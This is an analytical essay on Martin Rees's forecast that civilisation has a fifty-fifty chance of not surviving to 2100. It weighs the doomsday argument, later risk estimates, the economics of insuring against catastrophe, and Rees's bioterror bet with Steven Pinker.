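If the hazard is constant, Rees should be a little more hopeful now than in 2003, since almost a quarter of the period has passed safely. If it is rising, most of the danger is still to come and the odds have barely changed. The safe years are then also weaker evidence against Rees's estimate. Someone who had been undecided between Rees and the optimist, and thought the danger was rising steadily on either view, would have lowered their confidence in Rees's estimate only from 50 per cent to 49.

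Rees's forecast would look almost equally good in 2026 whether it was right or badly wrong. It is therefore too early for events to refute it or give it much support, so it has to rest on the arguments for it.

COVID-19 tested one of those arguments. Rees wrote in 2014 that English villages had carried on through the Black Death even when it halved their populations, but that modern societies would be vulnerable to breakdown once hospitals overflowed, which could happen with a fatality rate well under one per cent. In 2020 and 2021, COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in several countries. The World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths in those two years, roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's population. Governments, power grids and food supplies mostly kept working. Modern societies turned out to be tougher than Rees had suggested, though a deadlier virus might have a very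 different effect, especially if it frightened essential workers into staying at home.

### The doomsday argument

In a chapter called "The Doomsday Philosophers", Rees discussed the Carter-Leslie doomsday argument, which uses no facts about viruses or bombs. The cosmologist Brandon Carter devised it and the philosopher John Leslie developed it.

Rees explained it with two urns, one holding tickets numbered from 1 to 10 and the other tickets numbered from 1 to 1,000. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ticket and gets number 6. The chance of drawing that number is one in ten from the first urn and one in a thousand from the second, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the ticket came from the first.

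Now suppose we number every human being in order of birth. According to Rees, about 60 billion people had lived before us, so our numbers are near 60 billion. If humanity dies out or dwindles within a century or two, the total might be 100 billion, which would put us around the middle. If it flourishes for many thousands of years, the total might be 10 trillion, and we would be among the first one per cent. Carter argues that we shouldn't assume we are so unusual. As with the urns, our number is 100 times more probable if the total is the small one. Someone who had given the short future a 1 per cent chance and the long one 99 per cent would have to raise the 1 per cent to about 50.

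The main objection is that nobody drew us at random from all the people who will ever live. *If We're Doomed, it's not from First Principles* (2004), a blog post about Rees's chapter, illustrates this by imagining that we repeat the experiment. A second draw from an urn could produce a very different ticket, but anyone who asks tomorrow how many people have been born will get almost the same answer as today, and could never have got a number from the far future. London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* notes that the reasoning would have worked equally well at any other time. A Roman could have used it to conclude that humanity was nearly finished. Supporters reply that the argument misleads only those who live early, and that most people who ever use it will be right. But that reply also treats us as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, which is the point in dispute.

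Rees also had doubts about the argument. It reminded him of George Orwell's remark that only an intellectual could believe certain foolish things, although he found it hard to say exactly where the argument went wrong. It gives little support to his estimate because it concerns the number of people still to be born, and a civilisation could collapse and recover without changing that number very much.

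Rees also suggests in the book that the most crucial place and time since the Big Bang could be here and now, because this century may decide whether life ever spreads beyond the Earth. If so, and if a long future follows, people alive today are among the most important who will ever live. A later version of the argument, in Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice*, starts from the thought that this is very unlikely to be true of any of us. Given some assumptions about our period of history, Mogensen argues, that should make us more confident that humanity will die out within a few hundred years, because we would not be so important if there were no long future to decide. The objection about random draws seems to apply here too.

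### What the reviewers thought

Most reviewers admired the book's tone. Grayling found no scaremongering in it and thought Rees had surveyed the dangers with "dispassionate logic". A reviewer for Universe Today was relieved that Rees never ranted against science. In *Doomsday discourse*, the historian Nicolaas Rupke later treated the book as a representative example of how talk of doomsday, once found mainly in religion and science fiction, had entered mainstream science.

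Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who had long warned about climate change, was the most interesting sceptic because he agreed with so much of the book. He accepted that the environment was getting worse and that terrorism was hard to control. But he didn't think environmental problems threatened the survival of civilisation, and he doubted the fifty-fifty estimate because he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people recognise a problem. He also expected readers to remember earlier prophecies of the end of the world that had not come true.

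Those failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust prophets. They are weaker evidence about the danger, because most of the prophets lived before anyone had a weapon that could destroy a civilisation, and because nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of the end of the world. Tickell's faith in ingenuity is a better reply. Robert Park made a similar point in Issues in Science and Technology, noting how much the timing of a threat can matter. If HIV had appeared ten years earlier, doctors could not have detected the infection until patients developed AIDS. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth next century, they could, for the first time, make a serious attempt to deflect it.

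The hazard depends on a race between new dangers and new defences, and Rees gave much more space to the dangers. He had reason to think defence would be harder, because an attacker with an engineered virus needs the defence to fail only once. The argument that new defences can counter new dangers is strongest for natural threats, which don't deliberately adapt to evade a vaccine.

Fourmilab (2003), the shortest and most hostile review, made two complaints that do not affect the estimate. It accused Rees of giving flattering labels to people he agreed with and dismissive ones to everyone else, such as "futurist" for the physicist Freeman Dyson. It also pointed out that an endnote understates the number of protons and neutrons in the human body by 56 orders of magnitude.

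When Vision asked whether many scientists would agree with his odds, Rees didn't name any. He said people who considered him extremely pessimistic were in denial about the growing power of individuals and small groups.

### Later estimates

Several people have since estimated related risks, and newspapers tend to compare the figures as if they all measured the same thing. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, excluding any collapse from which people recover.

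In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament that separated the outcomes more carefully. Its participants included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They gave one probability for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and another for extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The figures in the table are medians. Yetman reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that there was more than a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade.

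| Estimate | Event | Period | Probability | As a constant annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | At least 50% | At least 0.7% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 17% | 0.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 9% | 0.1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years | To 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
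| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | 6% | 0.08% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% | More than 1% |

The tournament's definition of catastrophe is the closest match to what Rees told interviewers he had meant, a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. By that measure, his estimate is two and a half times the specialists' and more than five times the superforecasters'. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since repeated attacks could wear a society down over decades without killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year period, but they probably don't explain all of it.

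Ord's estimate is lower than Rees's, but it is for a much worse event. If both were right, and if every existential catastrophe began with a collapse, about one collapse in three would be permanent. That is hard to reconcile with Rees's view that extinction is very unlikely, unless survivors often fail to rebuild. Ord's total also includes disasters that might not involve a collapse, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny, so the fraction would be lower than a third. The tournament's participants also disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction. The specialists' median estimate for extinction is nearly a third of their median for catastrophe, while the superforecasters' is only a ninth.

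## The argument for insuring against unlikely disasters

In later lectures and books, Rees argued that some disasters are worth guarding against even if they will probably never happen. His case for precaution doesn't depend on his fifty-fifty estimate, which was a guess.

He developed the case over more than a decade. In the last of his 2010 Reith Lectures, a BBC radio series, he warned against unrestrained technology and asked people to focus on the long term, according to the Royal Society's *2010 Reith Lectures* (2010). In March 2013 he wrote an editorial for the journal *Science* called "Denial of Catastrophic Risks". A TED talk and a much longer lecture at Harvard followed in 2014, and then two books, *On the Future* (2018) and *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022). Put in order, the argument runs:

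1. This is the first century in which one species can decide the planet's future.
2. New technology gives small groups, and even individuals, the power to do enormous damage.
3. Global networks can spread a local failure around the world.
4. A disaster nobody has seen before is not necessarily improbable.
5. Societies neglect disasters that have never happened.
6. If a possible loss is large enough, it is worth paying a substantial premium to guard against it.

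If all this is right, governments should spend more on preventing such disasters and on preparing to cope with them.

### The first of 45 million centuries

The Earth has existed for about 45 million centuries, and in his TED talk, *Can we prevent the end of the world?* (2014), Rees called the present one special because our species now "has the planet's future in its hands". He gave three reasons in FUTURES Podcast's *Ensuring Humanity's Survival w/ Lord Martin Rees*: there are more of us than ever, we are more closely connected, and technology lets even a few people cause massive disruption.

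The claim is open to dispute if taken literally. Microbes called cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago, although they belonged to many species and didn't choose to do it. Nuclear arsenals date from the last century, and if Rees is right about how close the superpowers came to war in 1962, the twentieth century could reasonably be called the first.

This barely weakens the insurance argument, since a house is worth insuring whether or not the fire risk is new. Newness matters because we have no track record of surviving new dangers. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1 per cent chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 12 trillion. Survivorship complicates this calculation, as it did for the vacuum, but the natural risk is probably well below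 1 per cent a century.

We can't be as reassured about nuclear war, because the world has had more than one nuclear power only since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, we would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting to 2026 without one. In the Harvard lecture, Rees also said that we have been exposed to human-induced threats in general too briefly to be confident of surviving them for long.

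### What a few people can do

Building an atomic bomb requires large, specialised facilities, which inspectors can look for. But Rees (2019) pointed out in *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* that biotechnology uses small equipment with many innocent purposes, and that some people practise it as a hobby. His main example is a pair of experiments that became public in 2012, in which researchers in Wisconsin and the Netherlands made an influenza virus more transmissible, which he thought was surprisingly easy to do. The US government paused funding for such work in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later.

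Rees doesn't expect this kind of attack from extremists with well-defined political aims, because they couldn't predict whom a virus would kill. He most fears a loner who believes there are billions too many people on the planet and wouldn't care who died. This narrows the danger considerably, because such a person would need the skill and the equipment as well as the wish to kill indiscriminately, and would have to avoid both capture and accident. Cheaper technology removes only some of these obstacles. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who bet against Rees on a biological disaster, thinks the remaining ones reduce the risk much more than Rees does.

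Rees also holds that "whatever can be done will be done by someone, somewhere", regardless of regulation. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. In the 1980s a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock consulted the public, politicians and religious leaders about research on human embryos, and settled on a limit of 14 days' growth. Rees told the FUTURES Podcast that most other countries now follow the British guidelines. Rules sometimes fail, as in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. But he went to prison, and few people have tried to copy him. A rare breach like this is tolerable for most technologies, but Rees's claim matters when a single breach could be catastrophic, as with a lethal virus that spreads easily.

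### How a local failure becomes a global one

Modern life depends on electricity grids, international finance, air traffic control and factories that receive parts just before they need them. Rees worries that a breakdown in one place could cascade, as losses on American mortgages grew into a worldwide financial crisis in 2008.

Suppose ten identical power lines share a city's supply equally. If each runs at 60 per cent of its capacity, any four can fail and the other six can still carry the load at full capacity. If each runs at 92 per cent, the loss of one line pushes the other nine to 102 per cent, so they shut down too and the city loses power. Running lines nearly full is cheaper because the same supply needs fewer of them, but it leaves too little spare capacity to contain a failure. Companies that keep small stocks save money in much the same way, and they too have less slack when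 something fails.

One kind of failure can also set off another. In *Martin Rees Q&A* (Tucker, 2019), Rees said that, according to a 2012 US Department of Defense report, a cyber-attack by a state that brought down the eastern US grid would merit a nuclear response.

But networks spread help as well as harm. A village that would starve after a failed harvest can buy grain from elsewhere if it is connected to world markets. Rees himself says that there is enough food overall and that famines today come from conflict or bad distribution. His claim is easier to defend if it means that connection may prevent many small local disasters while making a few enormous ones possible. Harm would then have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the total. COVID-19 spread through these networks within weeks, but connected societies proved less brittle than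 the ten lines at 92 per cent.

### Unfamiliar dangers and neglected ones

Rees often repeats the maxim that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable. In *How easy would it be to snuff out humanity?* (2021), he credited it to the forecaster Nate Silver, who had taken the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling's remarks on Pearl Harbor. Silver applied it to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hardly anyone had imagined people flying airliners into buildings, so a student's odd behaviour at a flying school did not register as a warning.

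The maxim is true and removes a bad reason for dismissing a danger, but it gives no reason to believe in one. Most of the disasters a novelist could invent are both unfamiliar and improbable. Rees accepts this, and wants scientists to draw up a register of extreme risks and separate the credible ones from science fiction. That would be difficult because, as he admits, scientists have a "rotten record as forecasters" and the environmental predictions of the 1970s were far from accurate. In *An Excess of Reality*, a review of *On the Future*, Leskanich was suspicious of any book about the future because nobody can have concrete knowledge of what hasn't happened.

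The charge of neglect goes back to the *Science* editorial, which opens with the complaint that people in rich countries worry too much about air crashes and possible carcinogens in food, and too little about events that could devastate the world if they happened even once (reproduced in CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, 2013). In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, Rees (2014) compares this neglect to the temptation to stop paying for house insurance because even a great pessimist thinks the house probably won't burn down. He also blames politics, since a politician who acts on a distant danger burdens today's voters, while most of the benefits go to people decades from now or in other countries.

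Rees also offers a less obvious explanation, based on medieval cathedrals. The builders knew they would not live to see the cathedrals finished, but they expected their grandchildren to live much as they did and to value the result. We expect our grandchildren's lives to differ from ours in ways we can't predict, so we are less sure what to build for them. That is a sensible reason to hesitate over some investments, but not to neglect catastrophes, since people in 2100 will presumably still want food and a tolerable climate.

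Societies sometimes prepare for disasters they have never experienced. Physicists reviewed the safety of colliders, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to practise deflecting a dangerous one. Rees presents COVID-19 as an example of societies ignoring an unfamiliar danger, but influenza pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Politicians' focus on the short term, which he also blames, better explains the lack of preparation.

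### When a premium is worth paying

Rees's favourite comparison is fire insurance, but it is inexact. A fire policy pays for repairs rather than preventing fires, using money from thousands of owners whose houses didn't burn. Nobody outside the world could compensate it for a global catastrophe, so the spending Rees calls for has to go towards either prevention or resilience, the capacity to keep functioning and recover from a disaster, whatever its cause.

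Suppose a precaution costs c dollars a year and lowers the annual probability of a disaster from p₀ to p₁. If the disaster would do L dollars of harm, the precaution is worth buying when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > c

The left side is the reduction in expected loss. Risk-averse people might pay somewhat more, as homeowners do when they buy a policy that earns the insurer a profit.

In the Harvard lecture, Rees said that the usual calculation, probability times consequences, justified spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. He didn't show his working, but the figure is plausible. If a large asteroid hits once in ten million years and would kill a quarter of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2014, the expected loss is 180 deaths a year. If a billion dollars a year removed the whole risk, each death prevented would cost $5.6 million. US agencies routinely value a life saved by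 a safety rule at more than that.

The calculation is harder for an engineered pandemic because there are no past cases to count. Suppose a hypothetical programme of disease monitoring, checks on DNA orders and reserve vaccine factories costs $10 billion a year and would halve the chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people. If we value each life at a modest $1 million, the loss from such a pandemic is $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year.

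| Chance of the pandemic in a given year | Expected loss a year | Saved by halving the chance | Worth $10 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $500 billion | Yes, 50 times over |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $50 billion | Yes, 5 times over |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

Reasonable people could defend any of these probabilities, and the programme is either worth far more than it costs or a waste of money, depending on which is right. Its effectiveness is just as uncertain. If it lowered the chance of disaster by a hundredth instead of a half, it would break even only if that chance started at 1 in 100.

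We may still be able to decide without knowing the probability. Take someone who is 90 per cent sure that the chance is 1 in 100,000 but allows a 10 per cent possibility that it is 1 in 100. Their overall probability is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

and the programme is worth five times its cost. Even 2 per cent confidence in the higher figure would be enough to justify it. This is the best thing about the insurance argument. Rees doesn't have to show that the danger is large, whereas a critic has to be very confident that it is small.

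### Harm that is far in the future

The pandemic could happen next year, whereas money spent now on climate change would prevent harm late in the century. The amount worth spending on climate change therefore also depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year of delay. At 3.5 per cent, it is worth spending only $64 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in 80 years' time. At 1.4 per cent, it is worth spending about $330 billion.

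Rees sides with the economists Nicholas Stern and Martin Weitzman, who argued for paying a premium now against the worst climate outcomes. He thinks a standard discount rate in effect discriminates against people by their date of birth. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish campaigner who accepts the science of climate change, applies such a rate and concludes that helping today's poor should come first. Rees told the FUTURES Podcast that a rate of 3.5 per cent means not caring about what happens after 2050. That is an exaggeration, since at that rate harm 30 years away still counts for 36 per cent of its full value. He also noted that radioactive waste is an odd exception, because the rules require stores that won't leak for at least 10,000 years, which amounts to a discount rate of almost zero.

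His complaint about birth dates applies to only part of the discount rate. Economists also discount because they expect future people to be richer, so that an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is not unfair, but expected wealth is no reason to spend less on preventing a disaster that would leave people in 2100 poorer than we are.

### Whether a tiny probability can justify anything

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, anyone with a frightening story can demand money. Rees invited this objection in the TED talk when he said we shouldn't accept "even a one in a billion risk" of human extinction, because of the immense future that would be lost. Such a risk amounts to eight expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and about a thousand more if we count a trillion people who might live later. At $1 million a life, a crank whose doomsday theory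 had a one-in-a-billion chance of being right could claim about a billion dollars. Philosophers call an extreme version of this "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks a man out of his wallet by promising a sufficiently vast reward.

Rees saw part of the problem. In Quanta Magazine's *On the Best Use of Science to Safeguard Humanity*, he said physicists should be able to reassure the public at odds of a billion to one. But he had told his Harvard audience that he would feel uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that the chance he was wrong was less than one in a billion. He wanted an assurance that he doubted anyone could honestly give about new physics. He also pointed out that the same experiment might, at very long odds, reveal a new source of energy. A rule that counts tiny chances of harm but ignores tiny chances of vast benefit would forbid almost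 everything.

The better reply is that most of Rees's argument doesn't depend on such numbers. The pandemic programme breaks even at a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, and many people insure against misfortunes about that unlikely. Rees moved towards this position when he told the FUTURES Podcast that he preferred to talk about "extreme" risks, because it is very hard to think of a catastrophe that would kill every human being.

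In his Harvard lecture, several years before that interview, he said that people who study extreme risks would justify their salaries if they lowered the probability of a catastrophe by "one in the sixth decimal place". For a disaster that kills a billion people, a reduction of one in a million would save a thousand lives on average, which is a large return on a few researchers' salaries. But nobody could detect so small a change, so people running a useless research programme could claim the same success.

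### Who pays for caution

Precaution can also do harm, which Rees calls "the hidden cost of saying no", and the people it harms are often not the ones it protects. He thinks the European Union is too cautious about genetically modified crops, which the world may need to feed itself in a changing climate. He said that 300 million North Americans had carried out "a big control experiment" by eating them for 20 years without obvious harm. There was no control group, but such long use is still some reassurance. Rees also thinks people have exaggerated the dangers of nuclear power. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal, whose smoke also kills people.

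He judged mad cow disease differently. British ministers restricted the sale of beef on the bone in the 1990s, when nobody knew whether the disease would kill hundreds of thousands of people. By Rees's count it killed about a hundred. He thought the government had overreacted but had been right to be cautious at the time. His two judgements are consistent if precautions should be strict when little is known and loosened as evidence comes in. That approach requires evidence that is safe to collect. People could learn about modified crops by growing them, but releasing an engineered virus to study its effects would be catastrophic.

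Rees's remarks on the Cold War show most clearly how much caution he would accept. He compared nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette and said he would not have chosen a one in six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative were certain Soviet dominance of Western Europe. That choice is easy to defend in terms of expected deaths, but it would have sacrificed the freedom of a few hundred million people. Many of them might have preferred to risk war, and Rees acknowledged that nobody had asked them.

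### Security, privacy and freedom

Rees himself raises the hardest objection. If one person with a laboratory can cause a catastrophe, preventing it may require the authorities to watch many people. In the Quanta Magazine interview he described a "growing tension between privacy, security and liberty", and said that the global village's "village idiots" are harder to tolerate now that they could have global range. He has never said exactly how much privacy people should give up.

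Even intrusive surveillance might not work well. Suppose a million people have the skills to make a dangerous virus and ten of them intend to use it. A screening system that classifies 99 per cent of people correctly would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be dangerous. Someone working alone would be especially hard to pick out, because there would be no messages between accomplices to intercept.

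In his 2022 book, Rees wants nations to cede some sovereignty to organisations such as the World Health Organization so that they can regulate dangerous technologies, according to The Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022). His usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But he told Tucker that biological and cyber rules will be harder to enforce than nuclear ones because the work doesn't require conspicuous facilities.

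Some precautions avoid much of this conflict. Companies that make DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences without reading anyone's messages. Rees also wants a farmer in Vietnam who notices a strange disease in his animals to know where to report it, and the authorities to know how to respond. Early reporting and spare hospital beds help against any outbreak, so nobody has to identify the culprit in advance. They would do much less against the kind of virus Rees considers most devastating, one with a long incubation period that could spread widely before anyone fell ill.

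### What a cosmologist adds

Rees told his Harvard audience that astronomers contemplate vast expanses of space and time but still fret about everyday hassles like everyone else. They are, however, aware of an immense future. The sun has about six billion years left, and he thinks posthuman evolution could last as long as the evolution that produced us, and would be much faster because intelligent beings would direct it.

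The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how much worse it would be for a disaster to kill everyone than to kill 90 per cent of humanity. The death toll would be only about a ninth higher, but survivors of the smaller disaster could have descendants for billions of years. Rees called extinction "incomparably worse" for that reason in his TED talk.

Astronomers can estimate how long the sun will last, but that alone can't settle Parfit's question, which also depends on whether we have any duty to people who may never exist. It depends too on how likely a long future is. If humanity always had a one in a thousand chance of dying out each year, it could expect to last about a thousand years, however long the sun shone. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued more generally that the higher we think present risks are, the less value we should expect from the future, unless the danger later falls sharply.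 Rees gives one reason why it might. A self-sufficient settlement on Mars would allow advanced life to survive the worst disaster on Earth, although he calls it a "dangerous delusion" to think that most people could escape there.

The case for guarding against lesser catastrophes doesn't depend on the distant future. When the FUTURES Podcast interviewer asked whether a new theory of the universe's fate would change how people think about time, Rees replied that cosmologists' timescales are too remote from those of even the most farsighted politician, and that "it doesn't really help". A programme that halved the risk of a pandemic killing 100 million people would be worth just as much if the sun had only a thousand years left.

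## The bet with Steven Pinker on a biological disaster

Nobody can settle Rees's fifty-fifty estimate before 2100, but in 2002 he made a related forecast with a much earlier deadline. He predicted that a single case of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before 2021. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet him $400 that this would not happen.

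The forecast appeared on Long Bets, a website meant to make people more accountable for their predictions. According to the Long Now Foundation (2020), which runs the site, a predictor must supply a name, an argument, some money and an end date at least two years away. The prediction becomes a bet when a challenger offers a counterargument and the two agree on a stake. The foundation judges the result and gives the money to the winner's chosen charity.

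The timing favoured Pinker. Suppose someone in 2002 had put the chance of such a disaster by the end of 2020 at 50 per cent, with the same risk in each of the 18 years. With four years left and no disaster so far, that person should have lowered it to

1 − 0.5^(4/18) ≈ 14 per cent.

Rees expected the danger to grow, so his own estimate might have been higher, but an even-money bet was still a generous offer. He said he fervently hoped to lose.

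### Rees on engineered pathogens

Rees argued on the site that by 2020 thousands of people, perhaps even millions, would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, quoted this argument in the *Spectator* in December 2024. Rees worried about terrorist groups, but also about "individual weirdos" with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He thought regulations would be about as hard to enforce as drug laws.

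He and Pinker described the technology in more detail in a joint article for the *New Statesman*, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). The first draft of the human genome cost an international project $3 billion, and 20 years later a laboratory could read a person's genome for less than $1,000. Scientists had also learned to build genes and simple genomes from scratch. In 2018 a team in Edmonton reported that it had made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. This implied that somebody could make smallpox too, in which case guarding the last official samples is no longer enough to prevent its return.

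A designed virus might also avoid a trade-off that often limits natural ones. A virus that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so deadlier viruses often evolve to be less transmissible. Rees and Pinker wrote that the influenza experiments in Wisconsin and the Netherlands had overcome this trade-off by making a bird flu virus both deadlier and easier to catch. That overstates the result. The researchers made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, but none of the ferrets that caught the Dutch version this way died.

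The trade-off has exceptions. HIV can spread for years before it makes its host seriously ill. The virus Rees fears most would have the same delay, but would be highly lethal and spread as easily as a cold. Nobody has shown that such a virus is possible, and making one would probably be much harder than copying a known virus from its published sequence.

### Pinker's reasons for doubt

Pinker had written two books on long-term declines in violence, poverty, illiteracy and disease, and he thought the news gave people a distorted picture because it reports the worst events of each day. On Long Bets he wrote that forecasts of disaster tend to be exaggerated because a scenario seems more probable when it is easy to imagine, and because people regard pessimists as serious and responsible but optimists as complacent and naive.

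These are good reasons to discount a pessimist's confidence, but they don't show how large the danger is. To judge that, Pinker turned to the record of false alarms, including nuclear war between the superpowers, mass famine from overpopulation, and the Y2K bug, a fault in the way computers stored dates that some people expected to bring down civilisation at the start of 2000. Programmers spent years fixing Y2K, so that warning may have worked. The record is still better evidence here than it was against the fifty-fifty estimate, because a disaster with a million casualties would leave plenty of people to record that the prediction had been right.

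Pinker could find only two successful cases of bioterrorism. In 1984 followers of the Rajneeshee cult put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, none of whom died. Anthrax sent through the US mail in 2001 killed five people. He also cited an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet weapons programme, which killed 66. He argued that if an extreme kind of event has never happened before, it is unlikely to happen.

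He also thought that very few people want to kill indiscriminately. If there were many, every city would see bombings and sabotage daily. Fewer still have the knowledge, intelligence and discipline to make a superbug, and complicated plots tend to fail because somebody blunders, backs out or attracts the attention of the police. Each requirement reduces the risk further. Suppose a million people have the training, one in 100,000 of them would try to cause a mass killing in a given year, and one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Then

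1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01,

or one success a century. Rees's reply amounts to saying that technology keeps raising the first number and may raise the last. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the same calculation would give one a year.

This part of Pinker's case applies only to terrorism. Accidents happen without anyone intending to kill, and the kinds of blunders that ruin a terrorist plot also let viruses escape from laboratories. The deadliest of his three examples was an accident.

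He also left out a more troubling case, an influenza virus that reappeared in 1977 and spread around the world, killing about 700,000 people by one common estimate. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many virologists think it came from a laboratory freezer, through either an accident or a vaccine trial. If they are right, something close to the event Rees forecast had already happened 40 years before the bet.

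### One success is enough

Rees accepted that the world had improved in the ways Pinker described, but he thought the trends could make people overconfident. He compared them to a portfolio that rises slowly for years and then loses everything in a day. Pinker agreed that wars and pandemics have fat tails, meaning that extreme ones are unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. The two men disagreed about how much we can infer about a very large incident from a record of small ones.

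A simple fat-tailed model shows why this is hard to resolve. Take only biological incidents that kill at least five people, and suppose that the chance of one killing at least x people is

P(x) = (5/x)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1, about one in 200,000 incidents that kill at least five people will kill a million. If α is 0.5, about one in 450 will. Two of Pinker's three cases killed at least five people, and both values of α fit those two cases almost equally well. Decades of small incidents are therefore compatible with either a negligible or a serious danger.

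Pinker is probably right that a lone genius with a perfect virus is unlikely. Rees's answer in the joint article was that "even one feat is too many" if the damage spreads around the world. That is a good reason to take precautions, as in his general argument about insurance, but it doesn't help him with the bet, because his forecast would come true only if the feat happened by 2020.

### Covid-19 and the missing cause

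Covid-19 easily passed the casualty threshold. By Ridley's count, the disease had caused at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. The bet's terms also said casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, which would raise the total much further.

But Rees had worded the forecast to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted the bet otherwise. The result therefore depended on whether SARS-CoV-2 had passed to people from an animal or escaped during research. Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred, has live-animal markets and an institute that studies bat coronaviruses. If a researcher had caught the virus at the institute and carried it out, the pandemic would count as bioerror.

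When the bet fell due in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from an animal. Pinker could have claimed victory, but he and Rees immediately agreed by email to wait for better evidence. That March, the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely" in a joint report. According to TerraDaily, critics complained that the investigators had too little access and had not seriously examined the possibility of a leak.

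By the time the joint article appeared in June, opinion had shifted. The journalist Nicholas Wade had argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the Wuhan institute was doing "gain-of-function" research, which gives a virus new abilities, and that nobody had found an animal source. President Biden had ordered a report from the US intelligence agencies. Rees and Pinker noted that most experts still favoured an animal origin, but said no open-minded scientist could call the case settled, and they thought the bet might never be settled.

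They found some comfort in this, because proof of a leak might give an angry public someone to blame and lead to regulation broad enough to cripple medical research. Rees still felt this way years later, when he told Ridley, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan." He was afraid that an answer would make relations between the United States and China even worse. His fear is understandable, but his position is uncomfortable for someone who wants to prevent laboratory accidents, since investigators usually learn how to prevent an accident by finding out how the last one happened.

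### Two agencies out of eleven

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that Covid-19 more likely than not began in a laboratory. They borrowed this test from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that their original terms were too vague because neither man had expected the cause of an event to be so unclear. He wrote that a bet needs a fixed criterion and a deadline, while a scientist should keep revising a belief as evidence comes in.

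The test depended on what agencies were willing to say, and their silence counted in Pinker's favour. When Ridley went through the list in December 2024, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had taken no position on the virus's origin, and neither had the European, Canadian, German, Japanese, South Korean, Singaporean or Hong Kong agencies. He thought it hopeless to expect such a statement from China's agency or the WHO. The last agency on the list, Public Health England, had closed in 2021, the year before the two men adopted the test. A speaker at the Hoover Institution made a similar observation about the American and European centres, and said that most reports on the virus's origin had come from national security and intelligence agencies.

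A different list could have changed the winner. By 2023 the FBI and the US Department of Energy had both judged a laboratory accident more likely, the FBI with moderate confidence and the department with low confidence. Rees would have won if the test had required two intelligence bodies to reach that judgment, but he would have lost if it had required most of the American ones, since another Metaculus (2021) question on that point resolved as No.

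Shortly before the deadline, both men leaned towards a lab leak, the explanation that would have made Rees the winner. Rees told Ridley that the odds had "tilted in favour of the lab-origin of the virus", and that American scientists involved in the Wuhan experiments had a motive to play down a leak. Pinker said he would "now go with .6 for the lab leak" but still expected to win. These views were consistent, because the .6 was for an event in Wuhan, while his expectation of winning concerned a pair of official statements.

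The Metaculus question *health agencies claim covid lab origin* (2020) resolved as No on 2 January 2025. Its 588 forecasters had put the chance of a Yes at 1 per cent. Pinker won under the test he and Rees had agreed on. He had already written that winning would not settle the scientific question.

### What officials have said since

Less than a month after the deadline, the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. The CIA was not one of the 11 agencies, and its assessment would not have changed the result.

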